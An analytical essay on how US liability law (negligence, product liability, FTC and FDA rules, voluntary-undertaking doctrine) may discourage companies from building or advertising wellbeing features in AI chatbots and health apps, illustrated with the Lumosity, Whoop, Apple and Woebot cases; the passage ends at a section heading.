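# Liability as a Disincentive to Building AI Features That Benefit Users

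## How legal duties attach to benefit claims, knowledge and voluntary help

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which courts usually enforce by ordering the responsible party to pay. Companies that make apps, social media and AI chatbots can be liable under several bodies of law, some of which depend on what the company said about its product, what it knew, or whether it offered to help. A company can therefore take on duties it would otherwise avoid by making a benefit claim (a statement that its product improves users' health or wellbeing) or by building a wellbeing feature (a function intended to improve users' health or protect them from harm). If those duties cost enough, the company might do better to drop both the claim and the feature and compete on engagement metrics, such as time spent and return visits.

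Lawyers disagree about how much liability discourages companies from building AI features that benefit users, and the answer depends on the legal rule. The rules below are from US law.

### Two chatbots and the laws that reach both

Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same language model. One sells its chatbot, Haven, as good for anxious users, while the other sells Banter as entertainment and promises nothing else. Both chatbots have anxious users and a few suicidal ones, and both sometimes give these users dangerous answers.

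Negligence, the law of carelessness, applies to both companies. The injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming particular people), that it broke the duty, and that the breach caused the injury. On causation, California judges use the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) to instruct juries that the carelessness must have been "a substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to decide the negligence suits now pending against AI companies. That seems right, since users who come to harm were often in trouble before they opened the app.

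Under strict product liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design rather than in how one unit was made, and courts use two main tests for it. Under the test in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would have expected when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Misuse matters for Banter because it is foreseeable that lonely people will lean on an entertaining chatbot late at night. Haven's advertising arguably raises the level of safety an ordinary consumer expects.

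The other test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, one of a series of case-law summaries that courts often adopt. As FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* quotes it, a design is defective when "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The New Jersey Courts describe their version as a limited balancing of costs and benefits. This test can hurt the company that did nothing, because once Haven has a working detector for suicidal messages, a plaintiff suing over Banter can cite it as the alternative design.

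Strict liability may not apply to either chatbot, though. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, Ayanian notes, and they have not settled whether to treat a language model as a "product." Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, may also bar some claims.

### What a claim adds

Haven's advertising exposes its company to further laws. An express warranty is a seller's promise about goods that the buyer can enforce. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, any factual statement or promise about the goods creates one if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to create a warranty. "Fewer panic attacks within a month" would qualify, but "the best company you'll ever have" would not, because it is mere praise. The statute covers goods, so there is much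 the same doubt about whether it applies to an app subscription as there is with strict liability.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, can challenge Haven's advertising before anyone is harmed. According to the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, an ad is deceptive if it contains a material misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and a company needs adequate evidence before it publishes a claim. For health benefits, that means "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Inside Privacy reports that, according to the guidance, experts would generally require randomised controlled trials. FTC staff also count claims that an ad only implies, through a product's name or a picture, and they consider "may" and "helps" inadequate qualifiers. The guidance is not legally binding, but it draws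 on more than 200 cases since 1998 involving supplements and other health products, including apps. Haven's company could therefore face FTC action for claiming that its chatbot calms people before it has adequate evidence, even if the claim is true.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) policy exempts a low-risk product that claims to manage stress from device regulation, but not one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. A few words on Haven's download page could therefore determine whether Haven qualifies for the exemption.

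For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 specialists in health technology, policy and clinical care, and read more than 100 policy documents. The specialists drew a similar distinction. They likened some chatbots to nutritional supplements, which are sold to generally healthy people with a promise that they will feel better but little guarantee. They likened others to over-the-counter drugs, which are sold with a guarantee of relief for specific symptoms and have to meet clinical standards. The vaguer promise therefore costs a company less to make.

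Avoiding benefit claims gives Banter's company only limited protection. The federal rule, the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), allows the FDA to infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. One of its examples is a product that people use, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose the company never advertised. The law firm Sidley (2021) considers promotional claims "no longer the linchpin" of the decision. Other laws can also depend on more than marketing. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* says that user experience and a chatbot's own outputs might imply therapeutic support, and that state laws on "companion" chatbots could apply to features that simulate a humanlike relationship. A language model can also produce a benefit claim that no marketing department approved. Alston & Bird's *When AI Crosses the Line*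 (2026) describes a Pennsylvania enforcement action over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a psychiatrist.

### What measurement adds

A company that wants to benefit its users has to find out whether it does, and a plaintiff can use the findings against it. Under failure-to-warn law, a maker can be liable for not telling users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025) requires proof that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company distributed the product.

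The difference between "known" and "knowable" risks matters when a company measures how its users fare. Suppose Haven's company surveys its users and learns that people who turn to the chatbot during panic attacks have more of them three months later. No outside scientist has studied this, so the risk isn't knowable from accepted science, but the company now knows about it. Banter's company counts only minutes and return visits, so it has learned nothing it would have to disclose.

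That advantage is smaller than it looks. It lasts only until outside researchers find the same risks, and they have begun to find some of them. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which participants who used ChatGPT more showed greater loneliness and socialised less. A company can also face a warning claim in negligence, where the essential question, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence*, is whether a reasonable manufacturer would have given a warning. A company that deliberately avoided looking for risks may struggle to seem reasonable. A company that knows of a danger can also warn of it or fix it, so knowledge is most damaging to a company that learns of a danger and carries on regardless.

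Even so, commentators worry that companies have an incentive to avoid learning about risks. An article in Fortune (2026) discussed giving AI companies a duty like the one that the Tarasoff decision gave therapists, to protect people whom their patients threaten. The article warned that such a duty might lead companies to monitor conversations less, on the reasoning that they cannot be liable for what they do not know. This prediction concerns violence rather than surveys of mood, but the same reasoning applies to both.

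### What offering help adds

American law generally does not require bystanders to help. *CACI No. 450B. Good Samaritan*, from the Judicial Council of California, quotes the California Supreme Court's rule that a person who did not create a danger has no duty to assist another "unless there is some relationship between them which gives rise to a duty". Someone who does start to help, which lawyers call a voluntary undertaking, must use reasonable care.

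Section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts gives the usual wording, which applies to anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide services that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. They are liable for physical harm that results from their failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk, or if the harm happened because the other person relied on their help.

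The Kansas Supreme Court applied section 323 in *Sall v. T's, Inc.* (2006). In June 2001, lightning struck and permanently injured Patrick Sall on a golf course whose managers monitored the weather and sounded an air horn when storms came near. Sall had told his mother that the course would not be open if it were unsafe. The trial court dismissed the family's suit because a business has no duty to warn its customers of lightning. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. It held that because the course had chosen to monitor the weather and warn golfers, it could owe them a duty to do so carefully, and that whether the horn had sounded too late was a question of fact. If the course had never monitored the weather or warned golfers, the family would have had no claim under section 323.

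Most such claims still fail, and an earlier Kansas case shows why. Staff at an ice cream shop hurried two customers out of the door, and a tornado threw a truck into their car on the drive home. In *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores* (2003), the Kansas Supreme Court found that the shop owed them no duty. The shop had an emergency plan that offered shelter in its refrigerated milk room, but the court found that the plan applied only when someone had sighted a tornado or people at the shop could hear a siren. The staff also had not increased the risk, and the customers had never relied on the plan. The court quoted a standard treatise, which says that defendants who lose these cases have usually increased the danger, misled the victim into thinking it had passed, or cut the victim off from other help. California requires the plaintiff to prove added risk or reasonable reliance,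 under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 450A. Good Samaritan* (2025).

Section 324A extends the rule to third persons. If a company sells a school software that flags students at risk, the students could sue even though the school was the customer. Under the section's text, set out in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the company can also be liable for taking over a duty the school already owed. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* describes the section as California's standard too.

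Haven could have a detector that finds suicidal messages and alerts a parent, and the detector could miss one. If the company advertised the alerts and the parent stopped checking on the child because of them, there is reliance, and the case resembles the golf course. If nobody knew about the detector, the child was probably no worse off for its existence, and the case is closer to the milk room. The risk of liability under this doctrine is therefore greatest for help that a company announces and people come to count on. Banter's company has no detector, so it faces no claim of this kind, but it does face the claim that leaving the detector out was a design defect.

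### The company's decision in numbers

A company deciding whether to build a wellbeing feature can put all of this into one line. Building pays if

ΔR > ΔC + ΔL

where ΔR is the revenue the feature adds, ΔC is what it costs to build and run, and ΔL is the change in expected liability, which can be negative. Expected liability is roughly

L = H × p × D

Here H is the number of serious harms a year to which the product might have contributed, p is the chance that any one of them leads to a payment, and D is the average payment, including legal fees. A feature that protects people lowers H, but the claim, internal study or promise of help that accompanies the feature may raise p. Expected liability rises if p grows by a larger factor than H shrinks.

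The table uses invented figures, with D set at $5 million and a starting level of 100 serious harms a year. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and the last column shows the gain or loss compared with leaving the product unchanged.

| Option | Added revenue | Added cost | Harms | Chance of payment | Expected liability | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the product alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1% | 5.00 | 0 |
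| Build and advertise the feature; courts hold the promise against the company | 6 | 2 | 60 | 4% | 12.00 | −3.00 |
| Build and advertise the feature; courts mostly do not | 6 | 2 | 60 | 1.25% | 3.75 | +5.25 |
| Build the feature and say nothing | 3 | 2 | 60 | 1.5% | 4.50 | +1.50 |
| Build something that raises engagement | 8 | 2 | 110 | 1% | 5.50 | +5.50 |

The second row shows the perverse case. The feature prevents 40 serious harms a year but raises expected liability by $7 million, because each remaining harm is four times as likely to cost the company money. A company that considers only its finances leaves the feature out. In the third row, the same feature reduces both harm and liability. Because harms fall to three-fifths of their old number, the feature raises expected liability only if the chance of payment for each remaining harm exceeds about 1.67 per cent.

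A company facing the harsh courts in the second row can still choose the option in the fourth, building the feature and saying nothing about it, and come out slightly ahead. Liability then deters the company from making the claim but not from building the feature, although the company has less revenue to pay for it.

### The case that liability rewards prevention

An older and simpler theory holds that liability should not discourage companies from building features that benefit users. If companies must pay for the harm their products cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and a feature that prevents harm recovers part of its cost by reducing claims. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) sketches this position for chatbots, offering as one answer that companies be held to account and more internal guardrails be demanded of them.

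The best option in the table changes if courts already make companies pay for 20 per cent of serious harms, whatever the company promised. Leaving the product alone then costs $100 million a year in expected liability. If the advertised feature cuts serious harms to 60 and raises the chance of payment to 25 per cent, expected liability falls to $75 million and the company gains $29 million overall. The engagement project, which looked best before, now loses $4 million.

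The dispute is largely about how often companies that do nothing already pay damages. If they rarely pay, a helpful step that makes payment more likely can add more liability than the good it does offsets. If they often pay, a company that helps has little extra to lose and much to save. Someone who accepts the perverse case could argue either for less liability on companies that help or for more on those that don't, and the inequality alone doesn't settle which.

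Raising liability for everyone can also deprive users of useful products. Above the Law (2025) argues that developers who are liable for everything that flows from their technology will stop making it. In terms of the inequality, a company can also cut H to zero by withdrawing the product, but this ends whatever good the product did. Liability at any level also fails to reward a company for preventing harm it would not have been liable for. If Haven talks a user out of suicide over a lost job, its company has prevented a death for which it would never have owed damages, and no court pays it for that. Yet the company may have to pay damages if Haven tries to help and fails.

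### Claiming, building and turning to engagement

The worry about liability bundles together three questions, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One question is whether the law discourages companies from claiming a benefit. Researchers could test this by comparing what companies say with what their products do, before and after a rule or an enforcement action. An app that drops the word "therapy" from its website but keeps every exercise has changed only its claim. The law intends some of these changes, since the FTC exists partly to stop health claims that lack evidence, but it is troubling when companies drop claims that were true.

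Whether the law discourages companies from building features is harder to establish, because unbuilt features leave few traces. The best evidence would be a change in liability that affected only some companies or places, with a count of the features offered in both groups before and after. Internal documents citing legal risk as the reason for dropping a feature would also help. A closure or withdrawal alone proves little, since products also fail because of high costs, weak demand or better competitors.

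The remaining question is whether engagement is legally safer. It would help to know whether courts excuse companies from liability when they maximise time spent and promise nothing, and whether companies moved towards engagement when the duties attached to helping grew heavier. Revenue is the main confounder. In the table, the engagement project would come out $2 million ahead of the advertised wellbeing feature even if liability law did not exist. An adviser to health technology start-ups told Cooper and colleagues that a company that wants its product to be free sells advertising, and therefore needs people to use the product more. The adviser did not mention law, and had not yet seen this happen in digital wellbeing products but thought it could. To show that liability also pushes companies towards engagement, one would have to find a shift that revenue does not already explain.

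## The Lumosity and Whoop cases on wellness claims

The law's effect on benefit claims should be easiest to see when a regulator challenged a company's claims but the product stayed on sale. Two American cases come close to this. In 2016 the FTC sued Lumos Labs, almost entirely over its advertising claims for Lumosity, a set of brain-training games. In 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. The FDA objected to what the feature did as well as to how Whoop described it.

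### What Lumos Labs promised

Lumosity had 40 games, and subscriptions cost from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for life. According to the FTC, Lumos Labs advertised that 10 to 15 minutes of play, three or four times a week, could help people reach their "full potential in every aspect of life."

The more specific claims fell into three groups. Lumos Labs said the games would improve performance in everyday tasks, at school, at work and in sport. It said they would delay age-related mental decline and protect against dementia and Alzheimer's disease. It also said they would reduce impairment caused by stroke, brain injury, post-traumatic stress disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and chemotherapy. The company claimed that scientific studies proved these benefits. It bought hundreds of search keywords related to memory and dementia, so its advertisements could reach people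 who were already worried. It also gathered some of its testimonials through contests, with prizes such as an iPad and a trip to San Francisco, without telling readers.

Players could watch their scores rise, which made the claims feel true. FTC staff pointed out that a rising score might reflect better memory or only greater skill at the game. According to Associated Press' *Lumosity to pay $2M to settle deceptive ad allegations* (2016), more than 70 neurology and psychology researchers had signed a statement in 2014, before the FTC acted, criticising the industry's "frequently exaggerated" marketing. They accepted that players improve at simple tasks, but found no compelling evidence that the games reduce or reverse cognitive decline.

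### The evidence standard and the $2 million payment

Lumos Labs settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) contains the terms and sets two standards of evidence.

The higher standard covers claims about school, work and athletic performance, age-related decline, and impairment from health conditions. Before making such a claim, Lumos Labs must have human clinical tests of the product itself. The tests must be randomized, adequately controlled, double-blind as far as practicable, and run by qualified researchers.

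A lower standard applies to claims about any other benefit, including performance on everyday tasks. The company needs tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable, but it does not need a randomised trial. Whatever the claim, the company may not misrepresent its research or falsely say that science has proved a benefit.

Lumos Labs could still sell the games as fun and show players their scores. It could probably say that people who practise a game improve at it, since even the industry's critics agreed. It could also advertise that the games protect against dementia, if it first ran trials showing that they do.

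The order also gives the company an incentive not to make cognitive claims about new products. Apart from Lumosity and LumiKids, it covers only products that purport to improve or assess cognitive abilities, to treat or prevent cognitive impairment, or to alter the brain. If the company released a new puzzle game without making any such claim, the order would not cover it.

The court entered judgment for $50 million but suspended all but $2 million because of Lumos Labs' finances, on condition that the company had reported them honestly. If it had not, the suspended amount would become due, and for that purpose both sides agreed that $50 million represented the injury to consumers. Lumos Labs therefore paid 4 per cent of the agreed harm, and a penalty reduced in this way does little to deter a company with little money. The permanent limits on advertising, which also bind the two founders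 personally, probably mattered more.

Eleven months later, Entis (2016) reported in Fortune that Lumosity was still operating and releasing new features. In Next TV's *Lumosity Ad Claims Draw $2M FTC Settlement*, the company said the case reflected "marketing language that has been discontinued" and had nothing to do with the quality of its products. Lumos Labs had an obvious interest in saying this, but the order does restrict what the company says and not the games themselves.

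### How the FDA separates wellness from medicine

The FTC asked whether Lumos Labs had evidence for its claims. The FDA first asks what kind of claim a company is making, and it works through four steps.

1. **Intended use.** Under section 201(h) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The maker's claims are only part of the evidence for that intention.
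2. **The software exclusion.** Congress added section 520(o)(1)(B) to the Act in December 2016, as part of the 21st Century Cures Act. It takes software out of the definition if the software passes two tests together. The maker must intend it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", and it must be unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition.
3. **The type of wellness claim.** In its General Wellness guidance, most recently revised on 6 January 2026, the FDA accepts claims about general health that mention no disease, such as claims about stress, sleep or fitness. It also accepts some claims that do mention a chronic disease, if experts agree that a healthy lifestyle helps with that disease and the company keeps to a set form of words. The product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease, or "may help living well with" it.
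4. **Risk.** The product must not pierce the skin or sit inside the body, and it must not use technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls.

If a product passes the last two steps, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device. This enforcement policy is non-binding, and the agency stresses that falling under it does not show that a product is safe or that it works.

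Other functions have distinctions like the one already drawn for Haven between managing stress and treating an anxiety disorder. Suppose an app has breathing exercises, a sleep log and an attention game, and the company changes only its download page.

| Function | Sentence on the wellness side | Sentence on the medical side |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing exercises | "Helps you manage stress." | "Helps treat an anxiety disorder." |
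| Sleep log | "Keeps a sleep log which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety." | "Keeps a sleep log that relieves clinical anxiety." |
| Attention game | "Improves your concentration." | "Treats ADHD." |

The wellness sentences, and the one about treating an anxiety disorder, follow the FDA's own examples. The other two apply its reasoning.

The sentences on the left need not be truer than those on the right. The FDA's list of acceptable wellness claims includes enhancing the flow of qi "energy". The FTC could still demand evidence for that claim, as it could for "improves your concentration", but the FDA does not.

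Careful wording might not protect an app that scored a diagnostic questionnaire for anxiety, because its design would point to a medical purpose. A chatbot such as Haven has a further problem at the fourth step, because it is unclear whether a language model that occasionally gives a suicidal user a dangerous answer counts as low risk. The FDA's examples of risky products include sunlamps, lasers, implants and devices that stimulate the brain electrically, but none of its examples, risky or safe, is a chatbot.

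### The dispute over Whoop's blood pressure feature

Whoop introduced Blood Pressure Insights in 2025. After the user calibrates the wristband once with an ordinary cuff, it estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company says it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

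Whoop argued in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that this was a wellness feature. The company said that the feature helps members understand how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise, and that section 520(o)(1)(B) therefore excludes it from the definition of a device. Whoop also told users, during setup and again in the app, not to use the feature for medical decisions.

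The FDA met Whoop twice in May 2025 and read its written case, then rejected its argument in a *Warning Letter* (2025) dated 14 July. The agency's main reason was that an estimate of blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker says about it. The FDA had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned hypertension (high blood pressure).

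The FDA also cited Whoop's wording and design against the company. Whoop's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the app showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range. The FDA thought the disclaimers did not outweigh this, and it cited evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

Finally, the FDA said the feature would be too risky for the wellness policy even if its purpose were wellness. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension. If a doctor then got a high reading, the doctor and patient might both attribute it to nerves at the clinic, and the patient could go untreated until they had a stroke or heart failure.

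Under the "inherently associated" argument, Whoop's wording was almost irrelevant. A company that wanted to show people an estimate of their blood pressure needed the FDA's permission however modestly it described the feature, so the law here restricted what companies could build as well as what they could claim.

Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), lawyers who follow the FDA, called its approach aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising*. They noted that less than a month earlier the US health secretary had told Congress he wanted every American to use a wearable, naming Whoop among others. Orrick's *Will FDA’s Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) said the letter "sent shivers" through the industry, but Orrick is a law firm, and its description doesn't show whether companies cancelled any features.

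The FDA had threatened Whoop with seizure, injunctions and fines over its blood pressure feature, but a month after the agency's letter the company said it would not disable the feature, as Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported. Whoop knew what compliance would involve because it had already obtained clearance for its electrocardiogram feature, which records the heart's electrical activity. A reply on the company's forum mentions the "multi-year effort" this took.

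The company's gamble succeeded. The FDA changed its policy in January 2026 and ended the matter on 17 June with its *Closeout Letter* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", and that this applied to no other product. The modifications seem to have been slight. Whoop told MedTech Dive that it had moved the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would mistake them for a clinical classification. In Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, the company described its changes as "purely visual" and said they did not interfere with the feature's benefits.

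Whoop had the money to wait. In March 2026, with the warning letter still open, it announced $575 million in new investment at a valuation of $10.1 billion. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, later wrote that many experts had told the company its only option was to remove the feature. Ahmed presented the outcome as vindication, but a start-up with a few months of cash might well have taken that advice.

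### Apple's clearance

Apple sought FDA clearance for a feature that uses a similar sensor. Its software checks the Apple Watch's optical readings for signs of hypertension and notifies the user if it finds them. The FDA (2025) received the application on 21 February 2025 and cleared the software on 11 September, 202 days later. Apple had announced the feature earlier that month but held it back until the FDA cleared it, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Watch Hypertension Detector Coming Next Week After FDA Nod* (2025).

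The procedure, called 510(k), requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Apple compared its software with a hospital program that flags a heart muscle disease. Apple had developed the model using unlabelled sensor data from over 86,000 people and home blood pressure readings from over 9,800.

According to the public summary of Apple's application, the software notified 41.2 per cent of people with hypertension and correctly sent no notification to 92.3 per cent of those without it. In the study population, 31.4 per cent had hypertension. In a group of 1,000 people with the same rate, the watch would notify about 129 of the 314 with hypertension, miss the other 185, and wrongly notify about 53 of the rest. A notification would therefore be right roughly seven times in ten, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a person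 does not have hypertension. The description of the feature in the FDA's clearance states that the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension. It also limits the feature to adults of 22 and over who have no existing diagnosis, and excludes use in pregnancy.

Apple can tell users that they may have hypertension but does not give them a blood pressure reading, while Whoop gives them the reading but cannot tell them that they may have hypertension. Apple's statement is more likely to send someone to a doctor, but getting clearance to make it required studies, a wait, and continuing duties such as reporting injuries and following the FDA's quality rules. These burdens are trivial for Apple, so its success is weak evidence of what a small company would do.

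### What the January 2026 guidance changed

According to Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, the main change in the new guidance concerns noninvasive sensors. The FDA now accepts that a product can use them to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose and still be a wellness product. The maker must intend the numbers solely for wellness, must not offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device, and must not steer users towards particular medical decisions. If the numbers look like clinical values, the maker must have validated them. One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, much like Whoop's.

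Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) treats this as a departure from the agency's 2025 position. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still asks about intended use and risk, but defines low risk more broadly. Like Whoop, Samsung now offers blood pressure readings in the United States, through its Galaxy Watch, according to PhoneArena.

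The guidance could not change the statute, and it kept the existing line between stress and anxiety disorders. In a webinar on an earlier version, FDA staff had already given "manage stress" as an example of a wellness claim. A company with an emotional-support app therefore gained much less from the revision than a company with a wristband.

Wristband makers face new limits on what they can say. A product loses its wellness status if its advertising, interface or functions include diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance, or claims of "clinical accuracy" or medical grade. Whoop's earlier claim of "medical-grade" insights would now disqualify the feature. When a reading falls outside the wellness range, the product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, or keep alerting the user in order to manage a condition.

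The same list bars references to specific diseases, but a page earlier the FDA approves of software that "may help living well with anxiety". The list is in the middle of the passage on body measurements, so the FDA probably meant it only for products that take them. It does not say so, and a cautious lawyer might tell a client to leave out the word "anxiety".

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The discussion paper sets no rules, so a chatbot company deciding what to write on its download page still has to work from the January guidance.

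### The consumer-protection defence

The case for these rules is strong, and it starts with the fact that users often cannot judge health claims for themselves. A buyer can hear that headphones are bad within a minute, but someone who buys brain games to prevent dementia may wait thirty years for the result, and will never know how they would have fared without the games. Meanwhile, their rising scores make the games seem to work. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so a user whose wristband reads too low has no way to notice. Bad reviews and competition cannot correct claims like these, so somebody has to check them before people rely on them.

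Users can also lose much more than the subscription fee. Lumos Labs aimed its advertising at older people who feared dementia, veterans with brain injuries, and families of children having chemotherapy. Some of these people could have used the time and money for other things. The FDA explained to Whoop that false reassurance about blood pressure can lead someone to miss treatment that would have prevented a stroke.

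Requiring proof of health claims can also encourage companies to build features that work. If any company may say that its app prevents dementia, a company that spends millions on a trial gains no advantage over a rival that spends the same money on advertising. A rule that demands proof makes the trial worth paying for, because only the company that ran it can make the claim. On this view, the rules mainly discourage features that depended on an unproven claim to sell. Apple's clearance supports this view because it produced a published error rate that users and doctors can take into account. Whoop's account of its validation, as SGB Media relays it, gives the size of the training data but no error rate.

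Some medical researchers think the exemption for wellness products is already too generous. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* describes two papers in the medical journal JAMA suggesting that low-risk health technology may need closer scrutiny.

This defence seems right for Lumosity. The company said that studies proved its product protected people from Alzheimer's disease, but dozens of specialists had publicly said that such evidence was lacking. Users seem to have lost nothing when those advertisements stopped.

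### Which true claims the rules suppress

The FTC's standard stops some true claims because it stops unproven ones, and some of those are true. In a hypothetical example, a company has an app that might reduce anxiety. A trial would cost $2 million, the company thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of success, and advertising the benefit would add $3 million in profit. The expected gain of $1.5 million is less than the cost, so the company runs no trial and makes no claim, even though the app may well work. If the claim were worth $5 million, the company would run the trial. The true claims that the standard stops are therefore mostly those with small markets or those from companies that can't afford a trial.

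Wellness claims may be harder to support for AI products than they were for brain games. The FTC's order requires Lumos Labs to back its strongest claims with tests of the product itself, so the company cannot rely on a competitor's results. The order binds only Lumos Labs and its founders, but if the FTC applied the same condition to a chatbot, someone would have to decide whether a trial still counts after the company replaces the underlying language model. Companies now replace these models often, and a good trial can take longer than a model stays in use.

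The FDA's rules go further because they can block a claim that a company has already proved. Under the January guidance, a wristband maker must validate any blood pressure values that look clinical, but it loses the exemption if it advertises the "clinical accuracy" it has demonstrated. Similarly, a company with an excellent trial of its app in people with anxiety disorders might satisfy the FTC and still need the FDA's permission before promising treatment, which was an obstacle for the therapy chatbot Woebot. Requiring permission provides an independent check on the company's evidence, but getting it took Apple most of a year and took Whoop several years for its electrocardiogram.

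A company can say that its app helps people "manage stress" without submitting anything to the FDA. The line the FDA draws therefore encourages companies to make vague claims that are hard to disprove instead of precise ones that researchers could test. Of the ways liability might discourage benefit claims, this one has the best support in the two cases, because the FDA's own examples demonstrate it. It is also the hardest to justify as consumer protection, since vague claims do more to protect companies than to inform users.

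The evidence that these rules stop companies from building things is weaker. The limits on notifications are the most likely to do so. A wristband that detects a very high reading could help its owner by saying so and repeating the warning, but under the guidance, doing that would make it a medical device. Some companies have probably settled for the vaguer message, but nobody seems to have counted them. In the public cases, Lumos Labs kept its games, Whoop kept its feature with a redrawn dial, and Apple built a new feature and had it cleared.

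Those three are a biased sample, however, because the FDA sends warning letters about features that exist, and a company that dropped its blood pressure feature after reading Whoop's letter would have had no reason to announce it.

Neither case shows a company switching from wellness benefits to engagement. The law does give companies a reason to switch, because a game sold as fun needs no clinical trial, and Lumos Labs could launch one outside the terms of its order. But a company that avoids health claims still has to be careful about its other promises, and states have since used consumer protection law against AI companies over claims that their chatbots are safe.

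## Why the therapy chatbot Woebot closed

Woebot was a chatbot that taught people techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which treats depression and anxiety by changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. About 1.5 million people had used it by the time its maker, Woebot Health, closed the app on 30 June 2025. The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. If Darcy is right, users lost a working product because of the law, which the Lumosity and Whoop cases don't show.

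### What the trials found

Darcy helped run the first trial, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017). The researchers recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community who said they had symptoms of depression and anxiety. A computer assigned 34 of them to two weeks with Woebot and 36 to a government e-book about depression in students. Woebot followed a decision tree. It asked about the user's mood, suggested replies, and led the user through short lessons and exercises. Its opening messages compared it to a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

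Afterwards the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire and the e-book group 13.7, a moderate difference (Cohen's d = 0.44, or a little under half a standard deviation). The groups did not differ significantly on anxiety. The depression result is less convincing because everyone knew which group they were in and an e-book is a weak comparison. Also, 31 per cent of the e-book group dropped out, compared with 9 per cent of the Woebot group. The trial justified running a bigger one, but it didn't establish that Woebot could treat depression.

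Later trials gave mixed results. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom et al., 2025) compared a version of Woebot with group CBT by video in 141 teenagers who had come to a children's hospital for help. After four weeks, the Woebot group scored 0.67 points lower on depression than the CBT group. At the unfavorable end of the confidence interval, Woebot was 0.82 points worse, which was still within the two-point margin the researchers had set for calling it no worse than group CBT. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have been natural recovery.

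*Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 144 people who had recently given birth got an app built around Woebot and 123 were put on a waiting list. Among the 97 who had depressive symptoms at the start, scores fell by 0.7 points with the app and stayed level without it, a small effect (d = 0.16). The sponsor had stopped recruiting well short of the planned 450 people, so the trial was too small to settle whether the app worked, though Woebot probably helped some people a little.

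### The attempt to sell Woebot as a treatment

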